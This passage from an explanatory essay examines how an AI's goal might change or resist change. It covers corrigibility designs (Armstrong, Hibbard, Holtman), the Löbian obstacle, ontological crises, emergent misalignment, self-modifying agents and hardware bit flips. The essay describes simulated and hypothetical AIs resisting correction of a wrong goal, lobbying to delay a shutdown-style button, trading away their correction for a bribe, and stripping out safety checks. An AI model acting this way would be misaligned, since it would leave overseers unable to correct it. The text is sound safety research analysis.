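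These calculations assume that agents can read each other's goals and verify changes to them, and they don't show how often such bargains would happen. A single bargain would be enough to defeat the strict version of the filter. An authority could treat every change of goal as a new design that needs approval. If it could enforce this rule, it would also remove much of the incentive to press an AI to change its goal, because the AI couldn't comply. The rule would have to cover the proxies and programs that Omohundro expects an AI to use to get around such barriers.

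### When the approved goal is wrong

The authority will sometimes want an AI's goal to change. Suppose it mistakenly approved a weight of 0.3 on the neighbours' welfare. The plant AI then dumps the waste, which it scores at 10.5 a day, and the neighbours complain. The authority tries to raise the weight to 1, which would make the AI treat the waste instead. Under the AI's present function, treating the waste scores only 10 a day, so the correction would lower its total score by 500 over 1,000 days. The AI therefore has a reason to prevent the correction, as long as doing so lowers that total by less than 500.

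Goal preservation therefore protects a badly chosen goal as firmly as a good one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic agent would resist designers who tried to correct a badly specified utility function. Designing the AI to learn its goal gradually doesn't easily solve this problem. If learning changes the utility function itself, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn, because its future self would otherwise stop pursuing its present goal.

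Several researchers have therefore tried to design goals that an AI would preserve but that would still leave people some control.

### Armstrong's utility filter

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposes a filter that alters a utility function instead of accepting or rejecting it. In his scenario, a guard with a finger on a detonator watches an AI. The AI would normally plan to disable the guard or the explosives first. Armstrong wants it to be indifferent to whether the explosives go off, so that it has no reason to disable either.

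He makes the explosion depend on a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, that sets them off if X = 1 and does nothing if X = 0. His filter F leaves the utility u of every possible world unchanged unless X = 1. In those worlds, it replaces u with

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

where E is the group of worlds that share the same history up to X, and U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the average utilities of the worlds in that group where X = 1 and X = 0. After this adjustment, both results have the same expected utility, so the AI gains nothing by changing the odds.

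Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 100, and failure or destruction at 0. The takeover has a 90% chance of success if the AI disables the explosives first. If the AI ignores them, they go off 99% of the time, and when they don't, the takeover succeeds 95% of the time. Without the filter, ignoring the explosives is worth about 1 to the AI and disabling them is worth 90. With the filter, the AI gives being blown up the same value it would expect if the explosives had failed, so ignoring them is worth 95. The AI therefore ignores them and has a 99% chance of being destroyed.

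The averages have to be taken separately for each history. With a single average for all worlds, the AI might learn something that made one result look better again before the event.

Using Armstrong's filter doesn't require understanding the utility function u, so in principle an authority could apply it to every function it approved, including any approved by mistake. But the AI would still have its old goal, and the guard would have to notice the takeover in time. Armstrong also thinks people couldn't do a good job of sorting possible worlds by their histories, and he calls leaving that task to the AI potentially dangerous.

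Applying F a second time changes nothing, and Armstrong expects an AI with a filtered goal to choose only filtered goals when it improves itself. He admits this isn't guaranteed. Someone might threaten to destroy every AI that has the filter, which would give the AI a strategic reason to remove it. The AI might also keep the filter but raise the value of a takeover in worlds where the event never happens.

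### Hibbard's self-modelling agents

Hibbard tried to let an AI's goal follow human values as they change. An AI that improves itself can't work out in advance what it would calculate with more computing power, so the AI in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) learns from experience. It records its past actions and the values that resulted, builds a model that predicts those values, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. The model covers the AI as well as its surroundings, so the AI can learn that more computing power tends to bring better results.

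The AI gets its values by simulating what people would think of each history, and it is hard to decide which people it should simulate. If it simulates people as they will be after it acts, it can raise its score by making them easier to please. Its goal won't reflect later changes in human values if it always simulates people as they were at some fixed time. Hibbard could program the AI to move that time forward periodically, but the AI would still favour the old values in its calculations and might remove the updating from its own program.

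Hibbard's solution is to judge each action by the values people held just before it, and to score the action 0 if it raised their rating by changing those values. Suppose people would have rated the resulting history at 0.6 before the action and rate the same history at 0.9 afterwards. The increase of 0.3 comes from a change in the people, so the action scores 0. The strictest version of the rule forbids any such increase at any later time, which would also penalise an AI for teaching people to enjoy music. Two looser versions look at the average change or the trend.

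An authority that approved this design would be approving a procedure for finding a goal, and couldn't know in advance which goal it would find. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the AI would never learn to manipulate people, and suggests instead estimating the probability that it would.

### Holtman's corrigibility layer

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) designed a safety layer and tested it on a simulated car factory. The layer makes a utility-maximising agent corrigible, meaning that it doesn't resist when authorised people change its goal. The agent running the factory gets 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People eventually decide that petrol cars are harmful and press a button, after which the agent loses 2 points for each new petrol car. In each time step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use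 the remaining effort to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

Without the safety layer, the agent lobbied for delay. When one round of lobbying could postpone the decision by two steps, it delayed the button press for the whole simulation. Holtman could remove this incentive by adjusting the reward for electric cars, but only at one exact value. At lower values the agent still lobbied for delay, and at much higher values it lobbied to have the button pressed sooner.

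The layer makes the adjustment automatically when people press the button. It gives the agent a reward equal to the value it could have expected under the old rewards, minus the value it can expect under the new ones. With ten steps left and no discounting, the agent could have earned 200 from petrol cars and can now earn 100 from electric ones, so the layer adds the missing 100. The agent therefore has nothing to gain by influencing the decision. In the simulations with the layer, the agent built petrol cars until people pressed the button, then switched to electric cars, and it never lobbied.

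Goal preservation now helps the designers, because the agent has reason to protect its reward function, which includes the layer. Holtman proved that the agent stays corrigible, but only in worlds that meet certain conditions. One is that the agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function intact. Another is that nothing in the world reacts to which reward function the agent has, which resembles the assumption that strategic bargains violate. A more complicated version of the design doesn't need this second condition.

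In one of Holtman's simulations, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it removes the correction from its reward function. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 points for changing its reward function, it refuses until the offer exceeds 5,000 cars. But a penalty that large might lead the agent to spend heavily on protecting itself from meteorites, or to give in to anyone who threatened to alter its reward function, even if the threat was barely credible.

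Corrigibility can also make an agent plan poorly for the time after a correction. Before people press the button, Holtman's agent plans roughly as if they never will. In one test it improved the petrol-car line just before the switch and never used the improvement. In another it let its equipment for electric cars fail, until Holtman added a term that rewards maintaining such equipment. The term also stopped the agent from building a second petrol-car line that nobody could shut down. But it wouldn't stop the agent from building an unstoppable machine that made only petrol engines, because the new rewards penalise only finished cars.

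The designers in this example write both sets of rewards before they start the agent, so an authority could inspect both, and an intruder who pressed the button could only trigger the second set. For the same reason, the button can correct only the problems the designers foresaw, unless the second set simply rewards the agent for shutting down. A layer that accepted any new goal from its operators could correct far more, but anyone who stole the operators' access could install a malicious goal, and the AI wouldn't resist.

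## How a botched self-modification could change a goal

An AI with good reason to keep its goal can still lose it by accident. It may make a mistake when it edits its program, build a successor that it can't verify, or change its model of the world so much that the old goal no longer refers to anything. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes an agent that always chooses the best change and knows what each change will do.

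AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, the second relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervise the work.

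### A plain mistake

Suppose the chemical-plant AI tidies up its own program. Its utility function adds the plant's output to the change in the neighbours' welfare, which a separate module calculates. The old module gives a loss of welfare as a negative number, but its replacement gives the amount of harm as a positive number. The AI doesn't change the utility function, which still adds the two numbers.

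| Option | Output | Old module reports | Old score | New module reports | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the waste | 10 | 0 | **10** | 0 | 10 |
| Dump the waste | 12 | −5 | 7 | 5 | 17 |
| Poison the wells | 9 | −10 | −1 | 10 | **19** |

The new scores are the same as those of the malicious AI in the original example. An inspector comparing the utility function's text before and after the edit would find no difference. The AI might test the new module by replaying its records, but it has always treated the waste, so every record contains a zero and both versions score 10.

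OpenAI had a bug of this general kind in 2019, when it accidentally reversed the sign of a reward while training a language model. An AI that trains its successor instead of programming it can also fail to pass on its goal even if it makes no mistakes, because the successor may learn a different goal that fits the same training cases, as the CoinRun agent did.

### Proof before every rewrite

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the strictest defence against such mistakes because it requires a proof before every rewrite. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial program, its environment and its utility function. A search program then generates replacement code, paired with an attempted proof that switching to it is worthwhile. Only six instructions can alter a proof, and Schmidhuber designed them so that they cannot introduce an invalid step. When a proof succeeds, the machine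 runs the replacement code, which may rewrite almost everything, including the search program.

The faulty welfare module wouldn't pass, because poisoning the wells scores −1 by the present function and no valid proof from true axioms could show otherwise. But if the axioms wrongly described the module's output as a change in welfare, the machine could validly prove that the new module was better and then install it.

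Requiring proof also rules out many improvements. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that, even under a very simple test of success, any fixed proof-checker that accepts only real improvements misses infinitely many of them. Proving that a new program is better can require proving that the old one would run forever without giving the right answer, and no proof system can prove every true statement of that kind.

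Schmidhuber is less troubled by this, since people couldn't do much better where no proof exists. He also points out that the machine only needs to show whether switching or not switching has the higher utility, without calculating either one. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof search and takes almost no time to make, the proof may be easy.

### The Löbian obstacle

Proof becomes harder when the change is a smarter successor. Suppose an AI acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. (A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference.) It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. It can't check the successor's actions one at a time, because a successor whose every action it could foresee would hardly be smarter. So it needs a general argument:

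1. The successor will do something only if T proves that it is safe.
2. If T proves that something is safe, then it is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The AI can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. It can't prove the second in T for actions in general, even though it looks obvious. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists two formal obstacles to AIs that repeatedly improve themselves, this "Löbian obstacle" and Rice's theorem.

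The name comes from the logician Martin Löb. He proved that if T contains a proof of "if T proves X, then X is true", it also contains a proof of X. To see why, let X be "poisoning the wells is safe", and suppose T does contain a proof that X is true if T proves it. Logicians know how to write a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then X is true". The rest takes four steps, all of which can be carried out inside T:

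1. Suppose T proves L. Then T can also prove that it proves L, since checking a proof is mechanical. Combining this with L itself gives a proof of X. So if T proves L, T proves X.
2. By assumption, if T proves X, X is true. So if T proves L, X is true.
3. The last sentence is exactly what L means, so this is a proof of L.
4. Since T proves L, and L means that X is true if T proves L, X follows.

T now contains a proof that poisoning the wells is safe, and the same argument would work for any other statement. A system that assumed all its own proofs were correct could therefore prove any statement and its opposite, which would make it useless for checking safety.

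The AI could give its successor a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But each generation would be able to prove less than the one before, and eventually no useful weaker system would be left.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who described the obstacle in 2013, found some technical ways around it. One adds an unknown number k to the system. As long as k is above zero, the AI can trust a successor's proofs after replacing k with k − 1. Someone outside the system can show that k can be arbitrarily large, so the number of generations has no fixed limit. But it isn't clear what such an AI would think k counts.

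The obstacle may matter less to an AI that reasons probabilistically. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with noticing that it doesn't apply to such agents. They also sketch results on when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. These agents use versions of updateless decision theory, which roughly means that they follow the plan they would have chosen before observing anything.

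An AI's goal could change if the AI builds a successor without a proof because the expected gain outweighs the risk, just as the plant AI would rationally accept an upgrade with a one-in-six chance of making it malicious. An AI that insisted on proof would refuse to build the successor and would keep its goal, so Löb's theorem doesn't by itself cause any goal to change.

### Testing updates instead of proving them

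Developers of learning systems mostly rely on tests because proofs about such systems are hard to get. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. Their system adopts a change only with a statistical certificate that the change improves its score on a specified evaluation. If the utility function stays fixed, then with high probability the system's utility will never fall, although it may never rise either.

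Guaranteeing a low risk of wrongly accepting a change gets harder over a long series of changes. If the designers want at most a 5% chance of wrongly accepting even one of 1,000 updates, and divide that risk equally, they can allow each update only about 0.005%. Meeting that limit takes a lot of testing, and the system will miss more real improvements.

A certificate also covers only what the evaluation measures. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each pass a test while the AI gets steadily worse. For example, a test might have ten tasks, each with a time limit. The original AI can do all ten, but too slowly to score any points. Each update makes the AI fast at one task but unable to do another.

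| Version | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Abandoned | Test score | Tasks it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

No one is cheating, and the test measures what its designers intended. But suppose one of the slow tasks is working out how the plant's waste affects people downstream. An AI that abandoned this task would behave much like an indifferent one, even with a benign utility function, because it would no longer detect the harm. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally retesting with a longer time limit, which would reveal that the AI had abandoned the task.

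Bad updates can also pass by luck if the AI tries enough of them, just as a dangerous design can get past the filter if it is resubmitted enough times. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a better score on held-out data isn't enough unless the range of models the AI can turn itself into stays limited relative to the amount of data.

### When the AI's picture of the world changes

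An AI can also lose its goal by learning something. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes as the AI describes them, so it depends on the AI's model of the world, or ontology. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) explains the problem, called an ontological crisis, that arises when an AI replaces this model. Its example is an AI that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the AI switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not mention them at all.

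The usual argument for goal preservation relies on the fact that an AI normally judges a change by its present goal. That doesn't help when the change gives the AI new terms for describing the world, because its present goal gives no score to states described in those terms. The AI may want to keep its goal without knowing what would count as keeping it.

Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the AI's inputs, such as a reward signal, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the AI believes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is a proxy that the AI may try to manipulate.

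He suggests translating the old utility function into the new model. For each new state s, the AI estimates the probability φ(r|s) that it corresponds to each old state r. The value of the new state is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(r|s) × U_old(r)

where the sum runs over all the old states. To find φ, a program looks for translations in both directions that let each model stand in for the other as accurately as possible. It translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back and compares it with the direct prediction. It also checks that the two models predict the same observations.

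De Blanc tried this on an AI that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best translation matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. So the right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other position got 0, as most people would expect.

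If the AI's goal had instead been to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would assign that position a value of 1 and the middle position a value of about 0.5. It's harder to say whether this is right, because the designers never considered a corridor with a middle position.

The plant AI's goal might no longer include the neighbours. Suppose its old model gives each household a welfare score, and its new model represents individual people but not households. If the AI handled this badly and found no match for a household, the welfare term might be zero everywhere, leaving the AI indifferent to the neighbours' welfare. De Blanc's method could even reverse a goal in one special case. It uses only the structure of the models, so if two old states play interchangeable roles, swapping them gives an equally good translation. A goal that preferred one of them could then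 become a goal that preferred the other.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones. Even in the corridor example, his search program found several answers, and he reports the best of ten runs. He imagines a programmer could define a family of possible models and translate the utility function into each of them before switching the AI on. An authority could then inspect the translations as well as the original function, but this would cover only the models somebody had foreseen.

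### Which small errors grow

No real AI is perfectly rational, so it matters whether small imperfections stay small. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses Everitt and colleagues' model to study agents with four kinds of limitation. The agent may make slightly bad choices, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs, or care too little about the future.

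Suppose the agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each step and the correct discount rate is 0.9, so the most it can earn from any point onwards is 10. The table applies the paper's worst-case formulas to this agent.

| Limitation | Size of the error | Worst loss from step 1 onwards | Worst loss from step 45 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad choices | Up to 0.1 below the best total | 0.1 | 10 |
| Wrong utility function | Up to 0.01 per step | 0.2 | 0.2 |
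| Wrong beliefs | Probabilities up to 1 percentage point out | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Impatience | Discount rate of 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Only the possible loss from bad choices grows over time, because the agent discounts the future. If its choices at the start can be worse than the best by at most ε, the possible loss from step t onwards is ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 10. An AI with γ = 0.9 counts a loss at step 45 at just under 1% of its size, so losing the full 10 from then on counts as slightly less than 0.1 today. An AI that tolerates errors of 0.1 might therefore rewrite itself into a version that does good work for 44 steps and then poisons the wells. If it couldn't rewrite itself, it would still have its original decision procedure at step 45, and its choices would again be within 0.1 of the best.

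The other limitations don't grow, because the agent still chooses the best option according to its own utility function and beliefs. An AI with a slightly wrong utility function rejects any rewrite that looks worse by that function, so its error stays the same. Checking the utility function therefore protects against an error whose effect is constant, but not against failures to choose the best option, which can compound.

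The damage grows more slowly if the agent is more patient. With γ = 0.99, the most it can earn rises to 100, and an error of 0.1 couldn't eliminate all of that until about step 690.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct it. They also set a strict upper limit on the size of each error but don't consider how likely large errors are. An agent that made mostly tiny, random mistakes might keep its goal for much longer.

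### Emergent misalignment

An accident could change a goal, but the new goal would more likely be useless or indifferent than malicious. The closest experimental evidence of a change towards hostility is emergent misalignment, an effect Betley and colleagues reported in 2025.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment in which researchers took language models that already had safety training and fine-tuned them (trained them a little further) on answers containing computer code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to behave in toxic ways when people asked them about other things. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

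Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on insecure code that the data framed as educational. Neither set of models became hostile. The educational comparison suggests that insecure code alone isn't enough to cause the effect. A plausible explanation is that giving people flawed code they didn't ask for harms them, and the models learned something general about harming people. They wouldn't learn this from code framed as teaching material.

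The effect is much stronger on some questions than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They tried other learning schedules for one of the fine-tuning tasks, but found no strong cases where a model learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted that activity in similar directions for the training questions and the unrelated ones. So fine-tuning may partly bring out tendencies that the model already had. This is compatible with *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, which describes the effect as an erosion of the model's safety alignment.

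An AI could cause the same thing by accident. Suppose it trains its successor on a large collection of its own code without checking it well for security flaws. The approved objective might be "write code that works", which would not look malicious.

These models may not have acquired a malicious goal. Like GPT-4o's answer about curing cancer, a toxic answer is weak evidence of what a model would do. A model with a stable wish to harm people would probably show it more consistently. People also chose the flawed data deliberately, so the experiments don't show how often an AI would make this mistake by itself. The result is still a problem for the strict version of the filter, because a harmless-looking change can move a model towards hostility that nobody trained it to show.

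### Agents that change as they work

Some AI agents now modify themselves as they work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it "misevolution" when this leads to unintended and harmful results. They found it even in agents built on some of the best models of the time, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and some introduced security flaws when they made and reused their own tools.

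The memory result is a particular problem for a filter. An agent's memory is typically a store of text that it consults later, so its behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. Suppose the plant AI keeps notes on what worked and rates each day by output. Its notes would gradually fill with advice to skip the slow waste treatment. If it followed them, it would start dumping the waste, even though its approved weights had not changed.

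The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code, is a practical version of Schmidhuber's idea. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), it uses benchmark tests instead of the proofs Schmidhuber required, and keeps an archive of the variants it has produced. Its language models are frozen, so it can change its tools and procedures but couldn't corrupt a goal contained in the models' weights. It could still remove a safety check from the surrounding code if that improved its benchmark score.

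An agent that stops refusing dangerous requests or leaves a security hole has become careless about harm, not malicious. Misevolution is evidence that an agent can become less safe without anyone intending it, so it is more relevant to indifferent goals than to malicious ones.

### Checking again after each change

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) proposed layered mistake detection, which relies on several safeguards instead of one. If three independent checks each miss 10% of errors, only one error in a thousand gets past all of them. But checks often miss the same errors. Three tests that used the plant's records would all miss the reversed welfare number, because every record contains a zero.

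An AI could also keep its old version to score the new version's plans with the old utility function. The old version would catch the reversed number as soon as the new one planned to poison the wells, because it would still score that plan at −1.

The original version of the AI should judge each update, not just the most recent version. Suppose each version judges its successor and lets the weight on the neighbours' welfare fall by up to 5%, treating this as a harmless rounding error. After 18 such updates, the weight has dropped from 1 to just under 0.4, and the AI starts dumping its waste. The original version would have objected at the second update, when the total drop passed 5%. But the original may not understand the plans of a much more capable successor, and after an ontological crisis those plans may involve things that the original's model of the world doesn't contain.

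The authority could instead run the filter again after every change. Moser and colleagues prove that no fully automatic check that always reaches a verdict can accept every update that improves the AI and reject every update that doesn't. Their proof resembles Turing's. It constructs an update that performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. Making the check random doesn't restore the guarantee. Hiding the check from the AI makes the bad update harder to find, but the AI can still learn about the check by seeing which updates pass.

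A conservative filter avoids both this limit and Rice's theorem by rejecting some good updates. Moser and colleagues also show that the guarantee holds again if the authority limits the running time and the number of candidates, but the guarantee then applies only to the score within those limits. Their theorems don't cover a check that consults a person, which is a reason to keep people involved.

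But people review changes slowly. At a company where AI writes most of the code, they couldn't study every change closely without holding up the work, and they would be tempted to let another AI do it. An agent with a memory is even harder to check, because it changes a little with every task and there is no obvious moment to review it. An authority would probably have to set a threshold, such as any retraining of the weights, and leave smaller changes to ordinary monitoring. Shao and colleagues' agents could have lost their safe behaviour without crossing that threshold.

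## What random damage does to a goal

An AI's goal can change even if nobody edits it, because the hardware that stores it can fail. Computers store numbers as bits, each 0 or 1, and a stray high-energy particle can flip a bit. Defective chips can also miscalculate. If such a fault changes a value without triggering an error, engineers call it silent data corruption, which is rare on any one chip but happens regularly in large data centres. But the damage would have to change an AI in a very particular way to make it malicious.

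### How often hardware fails

A processor core is the part of a chip that carries out instructions. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes "mercurial" cores, which occasionally give wrong results because of minor manufacturing defects but otherwise seem to work. Google and Facebook both found a few per several thousand machines.

Training a large language model takes so many chips that faults are frequent. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), Meta blamed silent data corruption for six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated that an event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta used about 16,000 chips for its largest Llama 3 model, so its figure works out to roughly one event for every 400 years of work by a single chip. At that rate, a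 company with a hundred chips would see one about every four years. The true rate is probably higher, because the companies could count only the faults they noticed.

### Protecting a stored value

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. In a small version, four data bits a, b, c and d come with three check bits. The first check bit records whether a, b and d contain an odd number of 1s. The second does the same for a, c and d, and the third for b, c and d. If a flips, the first two checks fail. If b flips, the first and third fail. Each of the other bits also has its own pattern of failures, so the memory can locate any single flip and reverse it.

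This small version can't correct two flips. If a and b both flip, the second and third checks fail. A flip in c alone would produce the same pattern, so the memory "corrects" c, leaving three wrong bits instead of two. Server memory typically uses eight check bits for every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct any one flip and detect any two.

Another method is to keep three copies and go with the majority. If each copy has an independent probability p of being wrong, the probability that at least two are wrong is

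3p²(1 − p) + p³

When p is 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 3 in a million.

The table compares these methods for a 64-bit value, using an invented one-in-a-million chance that each bit flips between checks. Error-correcting memory has 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556 pairs of bits that could both flip, so the probability of a double flip is about 2,556 × p², where p is now the chance that one bit flips.

| Protection | What has to go wrong | Probability |
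|---|---|---|
| None | Any of the 64 bits flips | 1 in 16,000 |
| Error-correcting memory | Two of the 72 bits flip, and the memory reports an error it can't correct | 1 in 390 million |
| Error-correcting memory | Three or more bits flip, possibly without any report | 1 in 17 trillion |
| Three copies, compared bit by bit | The same bit flips in two copies | 1 in 5 billion |

A checksum is a short number calculated from a piece of data, such as a file containing a model's weights. If the data changes, recalculating the checksum almost always gives a different number. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a randomly scrambled file has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching the original checksum. A mismatch shows only that something has changed, so operators also need a clean copy to restore.

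All these figures assume that errors are independent, but faulty hardware can easily violate that assumption. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single fault corrupts all three copies, voting can't bring the risk below 1 in 10,000, however reliable each copy is. Error-correcting memory also can't help if the value was already wrong when it arrived. If a mercurial core calculates −1 instead of 1, the memory will store −1 perfectly, with valid check bits.

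Even a tiny risk can add up over a long time. A bit with a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping each year would almost certainly flip within ten billion years. Greenwood, in a forum comment, doubts that such a flip has to become certain over the lifetime of the universe. A possible event may never become likely, and the universe has only a finite time before it runs down. For instance, if better hardware halved the yearly risk every year, the total risk could never exceed two in a billion. That would easily satisfy the modest version of the filter, but not the strict one.

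### A flip in one stored number

Random damage is most likely to reverse a goal that depends on a single stored number. Suppose the chemical-plant AI stores its weight of 1 on the neighbours' welfare in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and seven give the fraction, which sets its exact value. The table shows what happens if one bit flips.

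| Bit that flips | New weight | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Sign bit | −1 | Poisons the wells |
| Highest exponent bit | Infinity | Fails to get a valid score for treating the waste |
| Any of the next six exponent bits | 0.25 or less | Dumps the waste |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.5 | Treats the waste |
| Any of the seven fraction bits | Between 1 and 1.5 | Treats the waste |

So a random flip in this number has a 1 in 16 chance of making the AI malicious. It is six times as likely to make the AI care too little about its neighbours, and half of all flips make no difference to what it does. (The infinite weight causes trouble because treating the waste changes the neighbours' welfare by zero, and infinity times zero has no defined value.)

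The danger of malice is even lower than these odds imply, because most of the bits in a real utility function would belong to program code, where a random change is more likely to cause a crash. If the function had a separate weight for each of a thousand neighbours, one flipped sign would turn the AI against only one of them. A single important number is also easy to protect, since three copies of a 16-bit weight take up only six bytes.

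### A flip in one of billions of weights

Most current AI systems don't store their goals this way. A language model has billions of weights, and usually no single one determines its goals. Suppose one weight is 0.01. Flipping its sign bit changes it to −0.01, which hardly matters in a sum of thousands of such terms, and flipping its lowest fraction bit changes it by less than 1%.

The highest exponent bit is far more dangerous. Flipping it in bfloat16 multiplies 0.01 by 2^128, which gives about 3.4 × 10^36. Any sum that includes this weight will probably be enormous, and the model will usually break. In float16, another 16-bit format, the exponent has only five bits, so the same flip multiplies the weight by 2^16 and gives about 655. This error is still large, but the rest of the network is more likely to compensate for it.

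Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit at a time in three language models with roughly four to nine billion weights. Each flip hit either a weight or an intermediate result while the model worked through 13 sets of questions and programming tasks. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by about five percentage points at most. But on a set of yes-or-no questions, one model's score fell from 84% without faults to 63% when the flip hit the highest exponent bit. It scored at least 80% when the flip hit any other bit.

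The models recovered from many faults because later layers diluted the error. Faults in the last three or four blocks of layers did more harm, since less of the network was left to correct them. Bfloat16 was the most fragile of the number formats that Huang and colleagues tried, and small integers were the most robust. Flipping two bits in the same weight lowered average accuracy by only about two points more than flipping one.

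Average results can hide rare but severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, with random flips in about three of every 10,000 targeted bits. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 of them (5.2%) its ability to predict text collapsed. The researchers isolated individual flips from the bad trials and found single bits that could cause such a collapse by themselves. Attackers who choose which bits to flip can do far more damage than random flips would. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that chosen flips made models produce harmful text, while random ones caused only isolated fluctuations.

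The experiments with random flips measured accuracy and text prediction, so they could miss a change of goal that affected neither. A damaged model can still write fluently while behaving differently. After some faults, for example, the DeepSeek model in Huang and colleagues' study switched from English to Chinese, the other main language in its training data. Switching languages isn't malicious, but it shows that damage can bring out another pattern the model has learned. Emergent misalignment suggests that some models have learned hostile patterns too, although nobody seems to have found that a random flip brings these out.

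### Faults during training

A fault that occurs during training can affect every later step. To find out what real faults do, Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 machines that a cloud company had taken out of service for silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. They set up the software so that healthy machines always gave identical results, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

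On the worst of the faulty machines, nearly 3% of the values in one part of the calculation were wrong, while three others made no errors in the same test. The errors tended to come in bursts, and some wrong values were more than a hundred times too large or too small. Yet the overall effect on any one training step was modest, with the faulty machines' adjustments to the weights differing from the correct ones by at most 5.1%.

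When Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate, the faulty machines' models gradually drifted away from the healthy ones, but their training loss, the usual measure of progress, was almost identical to that of the healthy models. The CoinRun agents showed that a good training score can conceal the wrong goal, so the similar losses don't prove that the damaged models learned the same goals as the healthy ones.

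The drift may not matter much more than the ordinary randomness of training. In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on multiple-choice questions. Most models from faulty machines did about as well as those from healthy machines. Their answers also differed from a healthy machine's model no more often than if that model had been retrained on a healthy machine with the same examples in a different order. If such small differences could change a model's goal, shuffling the training data could change it too, and testing the finished model would be the only safeguard against either.

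The one exception was a faulty machine whose model's training loss shot up near the end of training on one set of questions. The finished model got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model got 91% right. The models on two other machines had similar spikes earlier in training but had time to recover. A model that gets everything wrong would fail any sensible test, so this kind of damage is unlikely to get a harmful AI past an authority that examines finished systems.

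More recent studies inject faults deliberately to see where they matter. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults that produced invalid numbers, brief spikes in the loss and lasting changes in the weights. They could limit the harm by detecting suspicious updates and repeating the latest training step. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a fault's location matters a great deal when the model is processing text, with faults especially persistent in the calculations that determine how the model relates parts of the text to each other. By concentrating on vulnerable calculations like these, they kept training close to normal and slowed it by only 1.65% to 6.76%.

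### Checking the calculations

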